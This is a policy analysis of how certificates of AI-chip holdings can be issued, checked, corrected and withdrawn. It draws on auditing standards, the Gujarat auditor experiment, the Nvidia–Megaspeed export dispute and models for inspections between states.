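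A certificate must treat information withheld from the public differently from information withheld from the certifier. If the certifier has read the serial numbers of 1,000 chips in a military data hall, it can list them as verified and withhold the location. If it was not allowed in, it must qualify or disclaim its conclusion, or state that the certificate does not cover the site.

Auditing standards limit what a holder can keep confidential. When a company leaves required information out of its accounts, ISA 705 requires the auditor to describe what is missing. The auditor must also provide the missing information if it has enough evidence and doing so is practicable, unless the law forbids it. A holder that wants to keep certain details confidential should therefore agree on them with the certifier and the relying party before the work starts.

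### How long an estimate may stand

An estimate that nobody has to replace can remain in the inventory for years. Certifiers would repeat it in each new certificate, and readers might take its age as confirmation. Certifiers should therefore date each estimate by its underlying evidence, even if they have copied the figure into a newer document.

The time limit should depend on what evidence would settle the question. The operator controls the machines in the third hall, so a few months is enough to read their serial numbers, and the next certificate shouldn't contain an estimate for that hall. Suppliers' delivery lists may take longer to get because the operator depends on other firms for them. But the lists could be discarded in the meantime, since American exporters don't have to keep their files indefinitely.

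Some gaps will never close because every copy of the record is gone. The certifier can keep such an entry as a permanent estimate if it repeats the physical count for each certificate and records its failed attempts to find documents. If the holder could have settled the entry and didn't, the estimate should lapse. The certifier would then count those chips as zero when checking a floor, and as the most the hall could hold when checking a cap.

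## Checking a certificate and deciding whether to rely on it

A bank, regulator or treaty partner that receives a certificate of compute holdings often has no right to enter the holder's buildings, but it can still check a lot on its own. Starting with the easiest checks makes sense because a forged or outdated certificate should fail them.

### The relying party's checks

The relying party should first find out who signed the certificate, who chose and paid the certifier, and what gave the certifier access to the chips. It should also ask the issuer whether the certificate is genuine, using contact details found independently, since a forger can print a false phone number on the certificate. A certifier that claims to be accredited should have to say who accredited it, since no accreditation scheme for this work seems to exist yet.

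Checking the digital signature takes seconds. The relying party should then look up whether the certifier has since corrected or withdrawn the certificate.

Even an accurate certificate can mislead a reader who overlooks its date or scope. The specimen certificate for the invented operator covers every H100 the operator runs, whoever owns it. A bank that relied on that total when taking the chips as security could later discover that a leasing company owns some of them. The bank should ask for a breakdown by owner before it lends.

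How much the estimated share matters depends on the decision. In the specimen, 21 per cent of the chip count is estimated. If a loan requires 37,000 chips, the floor of 37,659 is enough. If it requires 38,000, the best estimate of 38,112 is high enough but the floor isn't. Reading every serial number in the third hall would raise the floor only to about 37,800, even if the estimate of 8,112 chips there proved right. To reach 38,000, the certifier would also have to enlarge its sample in the first two halls from 297 chips to about 800 and find every chip in the sample.

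The relying party can then compare the total with outside evidence. A public register of AI chips, if one existed, could show that two holders had certified the same serial number. For now, the relying party has to use suppliers' statements, trade data, building permits and published estimates such as Epoch AI's ownership database. Some of these sources are less independent than they look. For example, Epoch AI based its figures for CoreWeave on what the company told investors, so a CoreWeave certificate that matched them would mainly show that the company had been consistent.

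The most expensive check is to repeat part of the certifier's work, which the relying party can do only if the holder allows a visit and the certifier shares its working papers. Even a small repeat can detect fabrication. If the certifier had invented a fifth of its 297 serial-number readings, rereading 14 of them at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of exposing at least one invented reading.

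In the third hall, the relying party should count some racks that the certifier didn't, since a dishonest holder could have filled only the racks it expected the certifier to open. The certifier found an average of 31.2 chips per rack in the 40 racks it counted. If ten new racks average more than about 1.4 chips above or below that, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Across 260 racks, a difference of 1.4 chips per rack is nearly 370 chips.

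### What a digital signature proves

To sign a certificate, the certifier's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a private key, a secret number that only the certifier should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the file. If someone changes a figure in the file from 38,112 to 39,112 after signing, the fingerprint changes and the check fails.

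A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file. To check that the signer was the certifier, the relying party has to get the public key from a source it trusts, such as an accreditation body, and not from the email that delivered the certificate. Even then, a thief who copied the private key could produce valid signatures. The signature also doesn't prove when the certifier signed, because anyone can change a computer's clock. An independent timestamping service can confirm that the file existed by a certain time.

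None of this shows that the count is right. The signature would still be valid if the certifier had mistaken replica servers for working ones, or was corrupt and knowingly signed a wrong number.

### Updates, corrections and withdrawal

If a holder sells chips in October, its certificate for 30 June is still true, though less useful. The holder should have to tell the certifier about any movement larger than the agreed tolerance, which is 500 chips for the invented operator. The certifier can then issue an updated certificate with a new date and keep the original as a record of the June holdings.

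A correction replaces a figure that was wrong on the date it describes. Suppose the certifier reads every serial number in the hypothetical operator's third hall, adjusts for later movements, and finds that the hall held 7,850 chips on 30 June. That is below the estimated range of 7,959 to 8,265, though a 95 per cent confidence range misses the true number about one time in twenty. The corrected total is 37,850, and the floor falls to 37,550. The best estimate of the unexplained difference grows from 488 to 750 and now exceeds the tolerance.

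New evidence can also improve the result. Suppose instead that the suppliers send complete delivery lists, and these add up to 38,700 chips rather than 39,000. The difference shrinks from 488 to 188, and its standard error from 214 to 76. The difference is still about 2.5 times its standard error, so the certifier should keep looking for an explanation. But the top of the range is now about 340 chips, which is within the tolerance, so the certifier could remove the qualification from its conclusion.

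If the certifier no longer has good grounds for any of the figures in a certificate, it should withdraw the certificate. The digital signature will still pass the check after withdrawal, so the certifier needs to publish a signed and dated list showing which certificates are current, updated, corrected or withdrawn. It should also write to every relying party named in the certificate, because a bank that checked the list in July may not look again until the loan is due.

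Financial auditors have a comparable duty under International Standard on Auditing 560. If they learn of a fact that would have changed their report, and management doesn't warn the people who received the report, the auditors must try to stop those people from relying on it.

### Registrars, auditors, sellers and officials

| Certifier | Access | Skill | Independence from the holder | Liability |
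|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Ownership filings; sites only if a statute allows | Good with ownership records, less so with hardware | High if the holder can't influence its funding | Depends on the statute |
| Private auditor | Whatever the contract gives | Good at sampling and weighing evidence; may need engineers | Low if the holder chooses and pays | Mainly to the client |
| Chip seller | Its own sales records, serial numbers and monitoring data | Best knowledge of the hardware | Low if the holder is a valued customer | Under export law, mainly for what it knew |
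| Official | Export filings and legal powers at home; sites abroad with the host's consent | Good at investigation, but short of staff | No fee from the holder, but open to political pressure | Rarely to a relying party |

A contract or statute can change most of these general tendencies. Liability is the easiest to overlook. An auditor's client can sue over careless work, but in many countries a bank outside the contract can't, unless the auditor has agreed that the bank may rely on the certificate. The bank should get that agreement in writing before the work starts.

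A chip seller that certified a customer's stock would probably want the wording to be vague, because the certificate would be a record of what the seller knew. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under US export rules, Nvidia and the server builders aren't responsible for what happens to their chips after a reseller sells them on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. The companies must ask questions if they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

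### The proposal for accredited export auditors

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Onni Aarne and Grunewald propose requiring importers of certain controlled goods to hire a private auditor. BIS would accredit the auditors and approve their inspection plans, and the auditors would report suspected violations to BIS. BIS could introduce the requirement through export licences or as a condition for exports that don't need a licence.

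The proposal is meant to address a shortage of inspectors. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and it carries out about 1,500 checks a year on millions of controlled items. Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with high uncertainty, that BIS would need 6 to 14 full-time staff to run the audit programme.

By one estimate, about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. Most chips are at large sites, so the chance of detecting a diversion from a small site could be much lower. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of their purchase price. This cost is meant as an upper bound because auditors would have a reason to find cheaper methods.

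The figure looks low for an upper bound. Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so the figure allows just under $3,000 for each. That might pay for the basic visit they describe, in which the auditor counts the servers and examines a few more closely. It would hardly pay for the hypothetical operator's sample of 297 chips, which requires opening or querying about 285 servers.

According to Aarne and Grunewald's published summary, BIS can penalise an auditor that fails to carry out its approved plan, but the summary doesn't name a penalty for a false report. US export rules already prohibit false statements to BIS, which would probably cover an auditor's report to the agency. A bank or foreign regulator that relied on the same report would need its own remedy.

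### The Gujarat experiment

Importers would choose and pay their auditors under this proposal, and a field experiment in India gives some idea of how much that matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran the experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must submit a yearly emissions audit. Plants normally hire their own auditors. Plants in the control group reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

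The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The 240 control plants kept the usual system, while the researchers changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
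- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

In the control group, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a reduction of 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully for the treated plants, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better firms. The treated plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

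Gujarat already had safeguards much like those in the export-auditor proposal. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Under these rules, auditors in the control group still filed false reports in 29 per cent of audits. BIS accreditation may therefore achieve little if importers can choose a lenient auditor.

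BIS could instead assign auditors at random, pool their fees and have someone else repeat a fifth of the inspections. That would mean 168 repeat visits a year for every million chips. Repeat inspections may work better for chips than for pollution, because a serial number doesn't change from day to day as emissions do.

The effect probably won't be the same size in chip certification. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and they tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows which ones a chip scheme could leave out. They found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped. But the gap between the best and worst pay was 17,500 rupees, about $350 at the time, and a smuggler with many H100s could easily offer an auditor more.

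The experiment also dealt mainly with auditors who had reasons to please their clients. Random assignment does not keep an honest auditor from being fooled by replica servers. For ordinary holders, though, the result is a strong argument for having the relying party or a regulator choose the certifier. A bank could do this now by naming the auditor in the loan agreement and adding the fee to the cost of the loan.

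### Nvidia's assurances about Megaspeed

Aarne and Grunewald would also let manufacturers apply to become export auditors. Nvidia knows its own chips better than an outside auditor could, but a dispute over one of its customers shows that a relying party can't safely conclude much from a seller's assurance.

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. According to trade data described in EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026), its Malaysian affiliate bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026. At $50,000 per chip, that would be about 96,000 chips. The purchase total doesn't show where the chips went.

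In late October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had reviewed Megaspeed's use of its chips, and Nvidia said it had investigated and debunked claims of diversion. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren attributed to Huang the broader claim that he had counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. She accused him of lying, which is an allegation rather than a finding, and cited reports that some of the chips had turned up in Shanghai.

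Huang's sworn testimony on 3 December 2026 was narrower. Malaysiakini's *Nvidia* reports him saying that a team had visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion. But some chips were still in boxes, and Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to inspect some of them. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies that Nvidia would not ship to.

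A certifier in that position would have to list the boxed chips as uninspected. Even a complete count would have shown only what was there on the day of the visit.

The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. According to a joint statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026), the Commerce Department began looking into the company in 2024. In June 2025, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and federal agents inspected it in person. The Justice Department then took the lead. None of this establishes that Megaspeed broke the law, and the company denies wrongdoing.

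Events after June 2025 are disputed. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, continued to receive large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission. Either way, a certificate for "Megaspeed" would have to state whether it covered Speedmatrix.

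By December, Huang was more cautious than when he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia wants to ‘get to the bottom’* reports that he began a week of congressional hearings by saying that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China "to the best of my knowledge". In prepared remarks released before the Senate hearing, he moved further from his earlier view, acknowledging that recent media reports had raised more questions and saying that Nvidia would continue to investigate. Lawmakers who interviewed Huang and Teter said that Teter had contradicted parts of what Huang told them.

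Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, distinguishes between renting chips to Chinese companies, which he says Megaspeed has done, and smuggling chips into China, which he says it may have done. Even a perfect count of the chips would settle only the question of smuggling, because a Chinese company could use them remotely while every chip was in its rack in Malaysia.

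Nvidia also had reasons not to find problems. Megaspeed was one of its biggest customers in Southeast Asia, and Huang has admitted to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. He resigned in November 2026, and the board reinstated him on 23 November (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). President Trump, citing the attorney general, said officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* adds that independent directors will now oversee Nvidia's export compliance. That may improve Nvidia's internal checks, but a relying party would still be taking the seller's word about a customer.

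Officials aren't automatically more independent. In Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, unnamed sources describe a call from Teter to the head of BIS in late summer 2025. They claim that in the following weeks BIS staff had to route requests to Nvidia through him or get his approval. The report doesn't make clear whether Teter asked for anything specific, and BIS says it conducts all enforcement by the book.

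Officials may also lack the capacity to follow up. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit which found that regulators weren't consistently verifying where controlled exports to China end up.

### A state certifying its own chips to a rival

When a state certifies its own chips to a rival, its officials may have all the legal powers they need to enter buildings and demand suppliers' records, but they could use the same powers to make companies falsify those records. The rival can't sue the officials or have them removed from a professional register. A digital signature would help mainly by making it hard for the state to deny later what it had declared.

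The rival should therefore treat the certificate as a declaration that it still needs to test. Most proposals for AI agreements call for inspectors, and the two states could organise inspections in one of two ways.

In a joint inspection, both states' teams visit together and sign one record. To choose the sample fairly, each side can commit to a secret number, and once both have committed, they reveal the numbers and use the sum to select the racks. The teams also have to trust the equipment they share. Arms control experts have suggested bringing two identical devices, so the inspectors can pick one at random for the visit and take the other home to dismantle. A joint inspection is relatively cheap and lets the teams settle disagreements on the spot, but a convincing replica server would probably fool both teams.

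In parallel inspections, the two sides count separately and compare results. Suppose two teams independently sampled a hall like the invented operator's third hall, each with a standard error of 76 chips. Their totals should differ by less than about 215 chips 95% of the time, so a larger gap would need an explanation. Parallel inspections let the rival collect its own evidence, but they roughly double the work and let foreigners see more of the site.

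Argentina and Brazil have combined the two approaches for nuclear material since the early 1990s. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants under a shared agency, while the IAEA also inspects and draws its own conclusions. The two countries had already decided to cooperate, which may not be true of states racing to build AI.

Some chips will be at military or intelligence sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host cover sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection. A similar rule for chips could let the host hide screens and cabling as long as the serial numbers stayed visible. If the host refused inspection on those terms, the rival would have to treat the site as uncounted and assume it held as many chips as its power supply could run.
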